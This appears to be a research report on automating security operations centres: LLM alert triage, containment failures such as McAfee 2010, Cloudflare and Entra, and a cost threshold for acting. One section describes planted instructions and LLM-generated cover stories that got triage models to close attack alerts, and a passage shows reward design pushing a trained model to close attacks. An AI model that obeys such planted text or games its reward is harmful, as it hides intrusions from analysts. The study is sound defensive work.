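Without such a product, an analyst has to keep a theory in mind while moving between the SIEM, the firewall's records and other systems. The products reduced this switching and made investigations more efficient. However, the tickets in which participants recorded their findings may have become less accurate or less complete. This could offset some of the efficiency gain, because an analyst on the next shift may have to repeat work that the ticket leaves out.

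Senior participants wanted a balance between automation and help making decisions. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to performance, since they tended to do slightly worse with the products they liked more. The products also depended heavily on how well they were configured for each SOC, so an agency can't assume it will see the same gains. A buyer can't look up which products did well because the researchers had to keep them anonymous.

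Consistent procedures are especially important to the Navy's SOCs because military staff rotate out and new analysts constantly need training. The researchers also call alert fatigue a common cause of poor investigations and records, but they base this on earlier studies and their own experience with SOCs. Direct measurements of fatigue in government SOCs are still scarce.

### Language models left to decide alone

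Language models can read logs, look up context and give reasons, and in some tests they have sorted most alerts correctly. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts from one public dataset and 34 of 35 from CICIDS2017. But only five of those 35 alerts were attacks, so dismissing all 35 as false alarms would have been 86% accurate, and GPT-5 missed one of the five attacks.

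Models do much worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports a test in which GPT-4.1 searched a live SIEM containing recorded logs of a four-day staged attack. The researchers organised the model's work in five ways and gave each version the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The best version wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst wrongly closed 70.2%.

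Many of these mistakes followed searches that returned nothing. One version closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own answer made it less accurate. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

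The researchers then built a system that requires stronger evidence to close an alert. One agent collects evidence and commits to a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more searches. To close an alert, the system needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it, and an empty search alone does not qualify.

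This system closed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and, judging by its published scores, escalated only about a dozen harmless ones. The improvement is large, but the researchers tested the system on the same alerts they had used to work out what to fix. All but five of the attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of web scanning, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch quiet intruders.

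Canale also tested triage on the simulated company network. For each alert, a model received up to 25 of the events behind it and facts about the person or machine, such as usual working hours. If the model labelled the alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed it. The test covered two simulated days with a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, so plenty of harmless activity looked unusual.

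The models removed about 90% of the false alerts, which fell from 32.7 a day to 2.7 with Google's small flash-lite model and to 3.3 with the stronger Gemini 4. But of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found, flash-lite left 17 (44%) without any open alert and Gemini 4 left 12 (31%). The share of all attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and to 37% with Gemini 4.

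A stricter threshold would have been competitive with the language models. Without any language model, Canale's detection software found 41% of the attacks within the budget of ten false alerts a day. Gemini 4 produced fewer false alerts, but it also kept fewer attacks.

The models' errors were wrong conclusions drawn from real events. Neither model ever cited an event that was missing from its input. Without the facts about people and machines, flash-lite's recall fell further, from 30% to 21%, which fits what human analysts say about context.

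### Cover stories

Canale first planted direct instructions to the model in fields that attackers can fill in, such as program names and the reasons given for access requests. The instructions led Flash-lite to close only one attack and Gemini 4 to close none.

Plausible cover stories worked much better. Another language model wrote them. Its only feedback was whether the triage model had closed the case, and it tried again if not. The table excludes attacks that the triage model had already closed without a cover story.

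| Model | Attacks targeted | Closed after one attempt | Closed after four attempts | Closed after eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

Canale told the models to treat every field as data, never as an instruction. That does not help against an intruder's cover story, which contains no instruction and resembles the explanations that honest staff enter every day. Checking the story against a separate record, such as the list of approved changes, would be a better defence, as long as the intruder cannot edit that record.

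This test gave access to the model's verdicts, which few outsiders would have. More than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the activity malicious.

### A policy that limits what the model may close

Canale then put the model at the end of a longer process, in which fixed rules decide what it may close:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated container, go straight to analysts.
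2. Software combines the remaining signals into a risk score for each person or machine, and passes part of the risk on to others connected with it.
3. If an alert's risk score is 0.9 or higher, it goes to analysts and the model never sees it.
4. The model examines the other alerts. It can close one only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.
5. Every other alert goes to analysts.

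Steps 1 and 3 do not depend on the model's output, so a cover story cannot make the model close the alerts they cover. An attack can also raise alerts on several connected people and machines, and it stays hidden only if the model closes all of them.

The table shows the results on three simulated networks and on three new ones that Canale generated after fixing the design. An attack counts as lost if the model closed all the alerts for that attack.

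| Networks | Model | Attacks that reached analysts | False alerts a day | Attacks lost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | None | 61% | 17.8 | – |
| First three | Gemini 4 under the policy | 61% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Fresh three | None | 59% | 20.0 | – |
| Fresh three | Gemini 4 under the policy | 57% | 5.8 | 4 |

On the first three networks, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only 25 depended on the model. It lost none of the 25, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a model that lost one such attack in nine on average would still lose none of 25 about 5% of the time. The perfect result did not generalise to the fresh networks, where four attacks were lost.

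In seven attacks, the intruder could write a cover story and had up to four attempts to get the alert closed, but at least one alert about each attack also stayed open. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of these attacks, but not every alert about them.

The policy accounts for only part of the result. On one network, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks with the simpler detection software and 67% with the better one, at the same 3.3 false alerts a day. Removing the limits on what the model could close would have lost four more attacks across the first three networks but saved 2.5 false alerts a day. On both sets of networks, the better detection software achieved almost the same recall without a language model, within the budget of ten false alerts a day. In this simulation, Gemini 4 mainly reduced the analysts' workload below that budget and did not help them find more attacks.

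A more serious weakness is that the system misses most unfamiliar attacks. Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack and wrote ten more types afterwards. The complete system found 88% of attacks of the first 16 types but only 17% of the others. The overall figure of 61% therefore depends on the proportion of familiar attacks in the test. The 17% is more relevant to an agency that expects intruders to use new methods. The language model can't improve that figure, because it processes only attacks that have already raised an alert.

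Canale's detection methods did even worse on real logs. On the Los Alamos login records, with a limit of 100 false alerts a day, they raised only one correct alert about the staged intruders, which covered 19 of 169 attack cases. On detailed records from a computer in a US defence research project, none of the methods found an attack with a limit of ten false alerts a day. Both datasets lack the range of connected sources for which Canale designed the system.

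The simulated network had ideal instrumentation, with logs from every system and complete tables linking people to their devices and accounts. Few agencies have such complete records, and Canale accepts that the positive results are best cases. Canale, the study's only author, also built the network, wrote the attacks and designed the system for detecting them. The code is public, so others can repeat the work, but the results still need to be confirmed in a real SOC.

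### Alerts from a working SOC

The closest comparison is CrowdStrike's *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*. The researchers trained a model on 388,336 alerts from Windows computers, which analysts at a large SOC had labelled. They set the thresholds on the next two weeks of alerts and tested the model on the week after that. The test used recordings of real alerts, and the model did not close any alerts in the live SOC.

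The SOC's analysts were comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The researchers set the threshold to meet that target, but in the test week only 90.8% of the alerts the model would have closed were harmless. It would have closed 65% of all harmless alerts. A simpler model that gave a verdict without reasoning met the target, at 98.3%, but would have closed only 22% of all harmless alerts.

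Training on the SOC's own alerts helped. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no such training, recognised only 47% of the malicious alerts in a sample of 1,000. Its published scores imply that about 61% of that sample was malicious. If the whole test week had the same mix, the trained model would have automatically closed about 4% of malicious alerts. That is far lower than the 36% of attack alerts that Gemini 4 closed in Canale's first test, although the data and tasks were different.

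A target such as "98% of closed alerts are harmless" has the same weakness as accuracy: if at most 2% of alerts are true, software can meet it by closing every alert. An agency therefore also needs to know what share of the true alerts the software closes.

Rules that rely on a model's confidence need checking too. The small models that Canale trained as substitutes for Gemini 4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the rule in step 4 never stopped them. CrowdStrike's researchers trained a separate model to estimate whether each verdict was correct. When they tried an untrained model instead, its estimates were so uniform that no alert qualified for automatic closing.

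An agency that cannot send its logs to an outside provider might want to train its own small model, but the training can go wrong. In Canale's experiments, a model trained on labelled examples wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the share rose to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

The rewards may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alert. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, while sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, so the model could score higher on average by closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

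Canale treats this only as a possible explanation, because making the penalty for closing an attack alert five times larger had mixed results. A second pass through the labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, worked better. The model then closed 13% of unfamiliar attack alerts, down from 36%, and still closed 89% of the false ones.

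## What goes wrong when an alert triggers containment automatically?

When software acts automatically on a false alarm, someone loses a connection, a file or an account, often before anyone in the SOC has looked at the alert, whereas an analyst who wrongly escalates it takes up only some of a colleague's time. The worst wrongful containment on public record happened in 2010, when an ordinary signature affected police and hospitals. Learned detectors have held back legitimate e-mail for days at a time, but there is little public evidence of how often they interrupt government services.

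### What each action interrupts

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that staff already know the action was a mistake.

| Action | What stops | How fast staff can undo it | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping traffic | Connections from the blocked address or of the blocked type | Minutes, by deleting the rule | People outside, who may not know whom to tell |
| Redirecting a domain lookup | Every service under that domain, for everyone who uses the agency's DNS servers | Minutes to hours, because computers store old answers for a while | Staff, who may blame the other site |
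| Quarantining a file | Any program that needs the file | Minutes from a central console, or a visit to each machine that no longer starts | The user at once, or nobody until a program needs the file |
| Isolating a machine | All its connections, usually except the one to the EDR console | Minutes, if the agent can still reach the console | One person for a workstation, everyone who depends on it for a server |
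| Disabling an account | Everything the person or program could open | Minutes, or longer if the owner needs a new password | The owner, or whoever misses the program's output |

Reversing an automatic block is usually quick, but somebody first has to connect a complaint with the alert that triggered it, which can take hours if the alert looks genuine. Some effects also remain after the block is lifted. If a benefits server loses its connection halfway through a nightly payment run, staff have to work out which payments went through before restarting the run.

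### The wrong machine or account

On 29 December 2016, the Department of Homeland Security sent US utilities a list of technical traces that it linked to Russian hackers. Burlington Electric, the city utility of Burlington, Vermont, loaded the list into its scanning system. The next morning, an employee opened Yahoo mail, and the system raised an alert because the computer had contacted an address on the list. General manager Neale Lunderville told Fortune (2017) that staff isolated the computer immediately. Burlington Electric said in a statement that the alert concerned a single laptop not connected to the grid systems.

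The Washington Post first reported that Russians had hacked the utility, then corrected the story. According to a Fortune article on the correction (2017), the "code" was only an internet connection made when someone visited an ordinary mail service. Investigators reportedly found malware on the laptop later, but it was a common type, Neutrino. Isolating the laptop may therefore have been justified, though for a reason that was not in the alert.

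Burlington Electric's system matched an address against a list and used no machine learning, and people decided to isolate the laptop. Isolating one laptop for a while does little harm. But Lunderville thought most other utilities had received the same list, so automatic isolation could have repeated the mistake wherever someone's mail went through that address.

In April 2025, Microsoft's Entra ID, which many organisations' staff use to log in, locked accounts automatically. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes how Entra blocked their own account on Saturday 19 April. The log showed that a Microsoft component for handling leaked passwords had forced a new login to the account at 05:01 UTC, about a minute after the component first appeared in the organisation's system.

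According to a statement from Microsoft support, the company found some users' refresh tokens, which keep people logged in, in its internal logs. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but doing so accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked, and Entra then treated the accounts as risky. Nothing in the statement suggests that a learned detector misjudged anybody's behaviour.

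The administrator got back in by resetting the password, but a program that logs in by itself, such as one that sends payment files overnight, can't reset its own. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes lockouts at various organisations, where administrators doubted the alerts because the affected accounts had passwords used nowhere else. The published reports do not name any government offices among these organisations.

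### Services that others depend on

The harm from isolating a machine by mistake depends mostly on which machine it is. Suppose an agency with 10,000 machines isolates one by mistake every week, and 20 of the machines are shared servers that handle logins, name lookups or payments. If the mistakes were random, a shared server would go offline about once every ten years. But detectors flag unusual machines more often. If the mistakes were instead limited to 200 machines with unusual traffic, including the 20 shared servers, the agency would lose a shared server about every ten weeks.

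Blocking a widely used outside service has a similar effect. In September 2026, Microsoft's Safe Links, which checks links when people click on them, classified ordinary Google links as malware and stopped users from opening them. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) calls this a classification error, which could have come from either a learned model or a written rule.

An agency that automatically blocked its own mail or login service would do the same kind of damage as the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, on a smaller scale. In that outage, most users could not open their mailboxes for nearly 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that operations at some British hospitals were disrupted, some staff went back to paper records, and courts in Singapore and a system that Japanese officials use for daily work had problems. The cause was a software defect,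 and no false alert or containment was involved.

### One error on thousands of machines

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a new signature file, numbered 5958. One signature wrongly matched svchost.exe, a Windows file that runs many of the system's background services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined the file. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reports that the computers restarted repeatedly and lost network access. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) confirms the false detection.

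According to *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010), Kentucky's state police and the police and fire departments in Lexington reported problems. Several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries. The evidence for these effects comes from press reports, while the technical cause has been officially confirmed.

DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the central management tool organisations used to distribute McAfee's signatures seems to have spread the bad file faster, but could not undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connection. In repair instructions reprinted in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix*, McAfee warned people not to restart an affected computer until they had finished. McAfee said 0.5% of its corporate customers were affected, according to eWEEK's *McAfee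 AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. That figure counts customers, so it doesn't show how many computers an affected hospital lost.

A similar mistake in 2026 was much easier to repair. Around the start of May, an update to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, made it quarantine two DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses root certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine, so removing one can make legitimate websites and programs fail the check. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that a later update restored the certificates. The computers could still receive that update, whereas the 2010 quarantine had cut off the connection needed for a remote repair.

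Hanspal (2026) writes in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, a notice from DigiCert, that Microsoft confirmed an error in its "detection logic". The phrase could refer to a signature or a learned model, whereas McAfee's error was clearly in a signature.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage shows how many computers one such update can affect. It is not evidence about detectors' accuracy, because the update crashed the computers directly and did not cause a false detection.

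An error in a learned model that a vendor runs for all its customers can also affect every one of them. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service, marked legitimate messages from Adobe as spam for 50 hours. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that the messages resembled real spam. The next day, a model began marking messages from Gmail accounts as spam and quarantining them, and Microsoft did not announce a fix until 2 May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

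In these cases, learned detectors took automatic action by mistake. Many people write to public offices from Gmail accounts, so a claimant's documents could have sat in quarantine past a deadline without either side knowing. The reports do not name an agency where this happened. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* reports that Microsoft's engineers were again reviewing quarantined messages and restoring legitimate ones in February 2026. Exchange Online uses both written rules and machine learning, and it is unclear which failed that time.

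### A learned detector with a broken input file

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for many sites. A machine-learning model gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Site owners can write rules that block likely bots. The model needs a file that lists its features. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so the model can keep up with new attacks.

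On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the feature file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally lists about 60 features, but the faulty version exceeded the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed, and visitors got an error page. The older software gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots blocked many real visitors. Sites on the older software that did not use the score were unaffected.

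The wrong scores came from the broken file, not from a misjudgement of the visitors. The blocking rules treated a failed score like the score of an obvious bot. An agency could write its rules to handle missing or impossible scores separately, but it would then have to choose between letting the unchecked traffic through and blocking all of it.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack because the fault came and went, and the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. The fault was intermittent because only some parts of the database produced bad files at first. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. For part of that time, most customers could not log in to the dashboard, so a site owner who wanted to switch off a blocking rule there might have had to wait.

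The outage affected public services. New Jersey Transit warned that parts of its digital services might be slow or unavailable, PBS reported. Canadian Underwriter (2025) reported that New York City's emergency managers had reports of affected city services, and that the French national railway's website had problems. Neither report specifies whether visitors encountered a crash or were mistakenly blocked as bots, so it is unknown whether the false scores disabled a public service.

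### Blocks that an attacker provokes

An attacker can try to interrupt a service by making a legitimate user look dangerous. If an agency disables accounts after repeated wrong passwords, anyone who knows a user name may be able to lock its owner out. Some kinds of traffic do not require senders to prove their address, so blocking the apparent source can cut off someone uninvolved. Even when the address is really the attacker's, blocking it may cut off thousands of other people, since mobile operators put many customers behind one address.

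Deliberately triggering containment to shut down a service can take less skill than evading detection. The attacker only has to exceed the detector's threshold, and can check whether the service has stopped responding.

An attacker who could add a popular address to a shared list of suspicious addresses might also interrupt a service at every agency that automatically blocks addresses on the list. At Burlington Electric, a single entry caused an ordinary visit to Yahoo to raise an alarm about Russian spies, though there is no sign that anybody planted the entry. The Burlington, McAfee and Microsoft cases were all accidents, so they show the harm a wrongful action can do but not how often attackers try to provoke one.

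### Warnings to the intruder and lost evidence

Containment can also do harm when the alert is correct. When a machine suddenly drops off the network, the intruder using it learns that the intrusion has been detected.

Suppose an intruder controls four machines, and a detector has a 70% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. It finds all four in 24% of such intrusions and none in about 1%. In the remaining 75%, automatic isolation removes some of the machines and leaves the intruder in control of the others. The intruder then has a reason to delete logs or do damage early. In practice the detector's errors would be related, so it would find all four or none more often, but partial containment would still be a risk.

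The containment action affects how much evidence survives. Isolating a computer from the network usually leaves its memory and disk in place. Shutting it down erases the memory, which may hold the only copy of the malware, and reinstalling the system can destroy what is on the disk. Even isolation ends the traffic that might have led investigators to the intruder's other machines. Without this evidence, an agency may never be able to tell people whether somebody took their data.

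Waiting to collect more evidence is also becoming riskier. In December 2026, CISA confirmed that it had responded to numerous attacks in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of their work, including attacks on federal and state agencies. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that Canadian officials handled incidents in which intruders gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. If a team watched such an intruder for a day before acting, the damage could extend far beyond a few machines.

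### Response tools as targets

Software needs broad permissions to contain an intruder. A SOAR platform that can disable any account holds credentials for the login system, and an EDR console that can isolate one machine can usually isolate all of them. An intruder who took over either tool could exempt their own activity from detection, read what the SOC knows about them, or disconnect the whole agency. If playbooks run without approval, the intruder would not need an analyst to confirm the action.

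The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 is a partial precedent. The intruders tampered with Orion, which agencies had given wide access because it monitored and managed their networks. The case shows why intruders value software that already has such access, although Orion was not an automatic response tool and no machine-learning detector made a mistake.

If a language model reads logs and also starts playbooks, an attacker could plant a false explanation in the logs to influence which accounts it disables. The playbooks' permissions then set the upper limit on the damage, however well the model usually performs.

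### What deliberate shutdowns cost

Agencies also take systems offline by human decision, and these cases give a better picture of how containment affects the public. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which serves around 20 million people, switched off all its online services at about 21:00 on 26 November 2026, according to a journalist cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. Regular payments continued, but people could not log in or make new claims online.

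In a later notice, DWP announced that Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people use, was back online, though access might be intermittent. The department had to maintain telephone support for urgent cases. It promised to backdate new claims where appropriate and not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. It also warned that restoring services too quickly could put customers at greater risk. An automatic shutdown would have required the same arrangements, but officials would have had no time to make them beforehand.

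FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, took some systems offline in November 2026 after an intruder accessed a limited part of its network. The agency extended deadlines for affected banks and other filers, and its hotline for urgent reports stayed open, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

After a breach at the US Department of Agriculture, officials had to reset every database password, which forced them to reset every application too, according to an internal e-mail quoted in Hindustan Times' *US agriculture department hit by cyber breach*. The resets cut employees off from systems for farm loans and financial aid for days. Automatically disabling the accounts that programs use could cause outages in the same way.

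It is harder to tell how much disruption containment caused when attackers may have caused some of it. In November 2025, four London councils, three of which shared services, had IT problems. One of the three, Hammersmith and Fulham, said it was taking precautions to isolate and protect its networks, while Westminster said people were struggling to contact it. Computer Weekly's *London councils endure wave of cyber attacks, shared IT services hit* does not establish how much of the disruption came from the attack and how much from the response.

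In ITPro's article *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio calls precautionary shutdowns a "symptom of limited containment". An agency that cannot tell how far an intruder has moved may have to switch off everything. This is a good argument for containing intruders early, since isolating one machine could keep a whole service running. But Illumio sells products for containing intruders, and DWP has not published enough detail to show whether a smaller action would have worked.

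### Why wrongful containment may go unreported

None of these incidents clearly involved a learned detector shutting down a government service because it misjudged normal activity. Exchange Online's models held back individual messages, and Cloudflare's false scores came from a broken file. Such cases may still exist, because wrongful containment can easily escape public notice. A wrongly isolated workstation leads to a help desk call, and a citizen whose connection fails sees only a page that won't load.

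Vendors often disclose little. Microsoft did not reveal how many customers the e-mail problem of February 2026 affected. During the Entra lockouts, the administrator whose account Entra had blocked found no mention of them on Microsoft's service health dashboard, and Microsoft dated the alerts a day later than they appeared in the administrator's log. Many products also combine signatures with learned models, so an agency may not know which part raised the alert. Cloudflare was unusually open, and outsiders would probably never have learned about the zero scores without its account.

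Agencies also have reasons to stay vague, since details could help an intruder or embarrass the people in charge. When reporters asked about the outages at the Department of Agriculture, one senior official did not address the security incident directly and said outages sometimes happen "because there's updates". If an agency counts every blocked connection as a stopped attack, a wrongful block can even improve its figures.

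## When is automatic containment worth the risk?

Automatic containment makes sense when a wrong action would do little harm and a delay would let an intruder do serious damage. Most office computers meet both conditions, but an emergency dispatch server almost never meets the first, no matter how fast intruders become.

### How fast intruders move

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, tools such as ARTEX and Cairn that use language models to automate stages of an attack. According to MeriTalk, CISA wrote that the tools let attackers work faster and target more organisations, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Defenders are already stretched, and Greig reports that incident response firms saw 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year.

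Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that, for now, the tools sacrifice stealth for speed. That should make them easier to detect, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in the article that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour.

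How much that hour matters depends on how fast the intruder moves. Like Canadian officials, the FBI has seen attackers gain privileged access in under three hours, as Brett Leatherman of the bureau said in MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. Elastic, which sells security software, found that attackers used stolen credentials on average eight minutes after the initial infection, which is faster than most approval chains.

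Criminals often specialise, so that one group breaks in and another steals or encrypts the data. In Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the incident response business Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure doesn't measure how quickly an intruder spreads through a network. The hand-off is faster because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so an alert that looks minor may already involve a ransomware gang.

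Other intruders work slowly. Mandiant found that the median time to notice an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14 in the same year's cases, largely because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. An agency that mainly fears spies gains little from containing them an hour sooner if it takes two weeks to notice them.

### Who is asking for automation

In its alert, CISA asks organisations to rehearse their response plans, name the staff authorised to contain an attack, and make sure they can collect evidence quickly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, sums up part of this as "advance authorization". Press accounts of the alert mention no request for software that contains attacks automatically. The call to automate in MeriTalk's article comes from John Harmon of Elastic, a company that would profit from automation, and even he wants people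 to oversee critical decisions.

Other officials have also focused on authority. The FBI's Countershift campaign tells organisations to decide who can act in an emergency and to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, wants agencies' security chiefs to be able to decide "in a moment's notice", according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*. Naming a person in advance to make the decision could remove most of Roth's hour without letting software decide.

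The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drafted conclusions from a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whose organisations had already been compromised. According to the draft, as quoted by Help Net Security, approval chains that still need a human signature are among the hardest gaps to close. The Alliance also asks business leaders to choose which decisions they can delegate to AI agents.

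Defence and intelligence officials want both speed and continuity. ExecutiveGov reports that at a conference panel in August 2026, Mark Chatelain, chief information officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, spoke of building systems that respond to malicious activity within microseconds. Roger Greenwell, who holds the same post at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), said that national security missions cannot tolerate outages. Greenwell was discussing disruption in a crisis and the need to patch faster, not false alarms, but a mistaken containment also causes an outage.

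Nobody can approve an action within microseconds, so the two aims are compatible only if the software is almost never wrong or its actions interrupt nothing important. Edacheril Mathew of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the same panel that about 600 organisations connect to one top-level intelligence network, and that without clear limits, an autonomous system's actions could affect every connected network.

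### A rule for acting on an alert

Suppose that an alert has probability p of concerning a real attack. Acting at once on a real attack saves B, after subtracting the cost of the outage. Acting on a false alert costs C. The average gain from acting is then:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive, and acting is worthwhile, when:

p > C / (B + C)

B includes only what the agency saves by acting now instead of waiting for a person. It is small if an analyst responds within five minutes, and much larger if nobody is on duty until Monday. All the amounts in the table are invented, with B fixed at $200,000 and only the cost of a mistake varying.

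| Machine | Cost of a wrongful isolation (C) | Act if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer | $2,000 | 1% |
| Shared file server | $50,000 | 20% |
| Payments server | $600,000 | 75% |
| Emergency dispatch server | $5 million | 96% |

An agency could isolate the office computer on a weak suspicion, but it would need to be nearly certain before isolating the dispatch server. Different estimates would change every threshold, so the order of the rows is more useful than the percentages.

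B also depends on an assumption about how much damage the attack would do. If the outage costs the same whether or not the attack is real, B + C equals the damage that acting prevents, which is $5.2 million in the last row. If the attack would do less than $5 million of damage, isolating the server would be a mistake even if the attack were certain to be real.

The rule also has to count each intrusion once, however many alerts it raises. The detector that examines 10 million flows a day raises about 99 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so just under 1% of its alerts are true, almost exactly the threshold for an office computer. Acting on all of them would save $19.8 million and cost $20 million if each true alert were a separate intrusion. If all 99 belong to one intrusion, the agency saves only $200,000. Even if the false alerts came from only 200 machines, isolating those would cost $400,000.

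### Where the rule breaks

The rule requires a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a detector on a dataset in which half the flows are attacks, and 97% of the flows that score 0.97 there really are attacks. On a network where one flow in 100,000 is an attack, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. An agency that treated the score as a probability would isolate its dispatch server, although the evidence would not justify isolating an office computer.

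Checking whether scores match reality, which is called calibration, is hardest for critical systems such as dispatch servers, where it matters most. To be 95% confident that more than 96% of the alerts about these servers are true, an agency would need to see about 77 true alerts in a row, and few agencies will ever suffer that many attacks on them. Scores can also lose their calibration within days, as CrowdStrike's threshold for closing alerts did.

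Errors that affect many machines at once, like those caused by McAfee's faulty signature in 2010, are a separate problem. Isolating one claims officer's computer may cost $2,000 because a colleague can take over the work. Isolating all 300 computers in the claims office would cost far more than 300 times that, because nobody would be left to process claims. A rule applied to each alert separately would still allow all 300 isolations.

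Much of C may also fall on people outside the agency. If a dispatch centre counted only the $20,000 it would spend on repairs and overtime, and left out the harm to people waiting for ambulances, its threshold would drop from 96% to 9%. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* gives an example of harm to the public. Travellers slept in airports for a weekend during a recent nationwide halt to US air traffic, which the transportation secretary blamed on a badly configured router. An agency that leaves out the public's losses from stolen data sets B too low, which makes its threshold too high.

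Finally, attackers can learn the rule and adapt to it. An intruder who wants the dispatch server offline can stage an obvious attack on it. The alert would be true, but isolating the server would give the intruder what they wanted, so B would be negative. An intruder who wants to stay in the network can try to keep every alert below the threshold. Past data on how often alerts were true may be a poor guide, because the attackers in that data had no automatic response to exploit or avoid.

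### Actions chosen for low regret

An agency can often lower C by choosing a different action. Suppose the dispatch server doesn't need to contact the internet. Cutting off only its outgoing internet connections might cost $10,000 if the alert is false. If that still saved $200,000 in a real attack, the threshold would fall from 96% to about 5%.

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory have built a method on this idea. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts responses by benefit and by regret, meaning the harm an action could do to normal operations:

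| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Already common, such as removing known malware | Needs oversight, such as blocking an essential website that attackers have compromised |
| **Low benefit** | Best place to add automation, such as blocking a suspicious address that nobody has contacted | Investigate first and do not automate |

"Benefit" here includes how well confirmed the threat is, so it combines p and B. When C is close to zero, acting is worthwhile even at a low probability, so the engineers recommend adding automation where the threat is still unconfirmed. But one of their low-regret examples, locking an account after repeated login failures, is not safe, because an attacker can trigger the lock on purpose.

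Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, explains how to apply the method to the indicators that organisations share with each other:

1. Software discards indicators that local rules identify as false, and those that existing tools already block.
2. It compares the rest with an allow list of addresses, sites and files that the organisation depends on, and sends any match to an analyst.
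3. It searches the organisation's records for any past contact with the indicator. If there has been none, it blocks the indicator at once.
4. It runs further checks on the others, blocks those that pass, and leaves the remainder to an analyst.
5. It records every block in a form that staff can easily reverse.

In earlier trials, up to 99% of genuine indicators passed the test in step 3. The method would probably have prevented a wrongful block at Burlington Electric, because employees used Yahoo mail and the suspicious address would have gone to an analyst.

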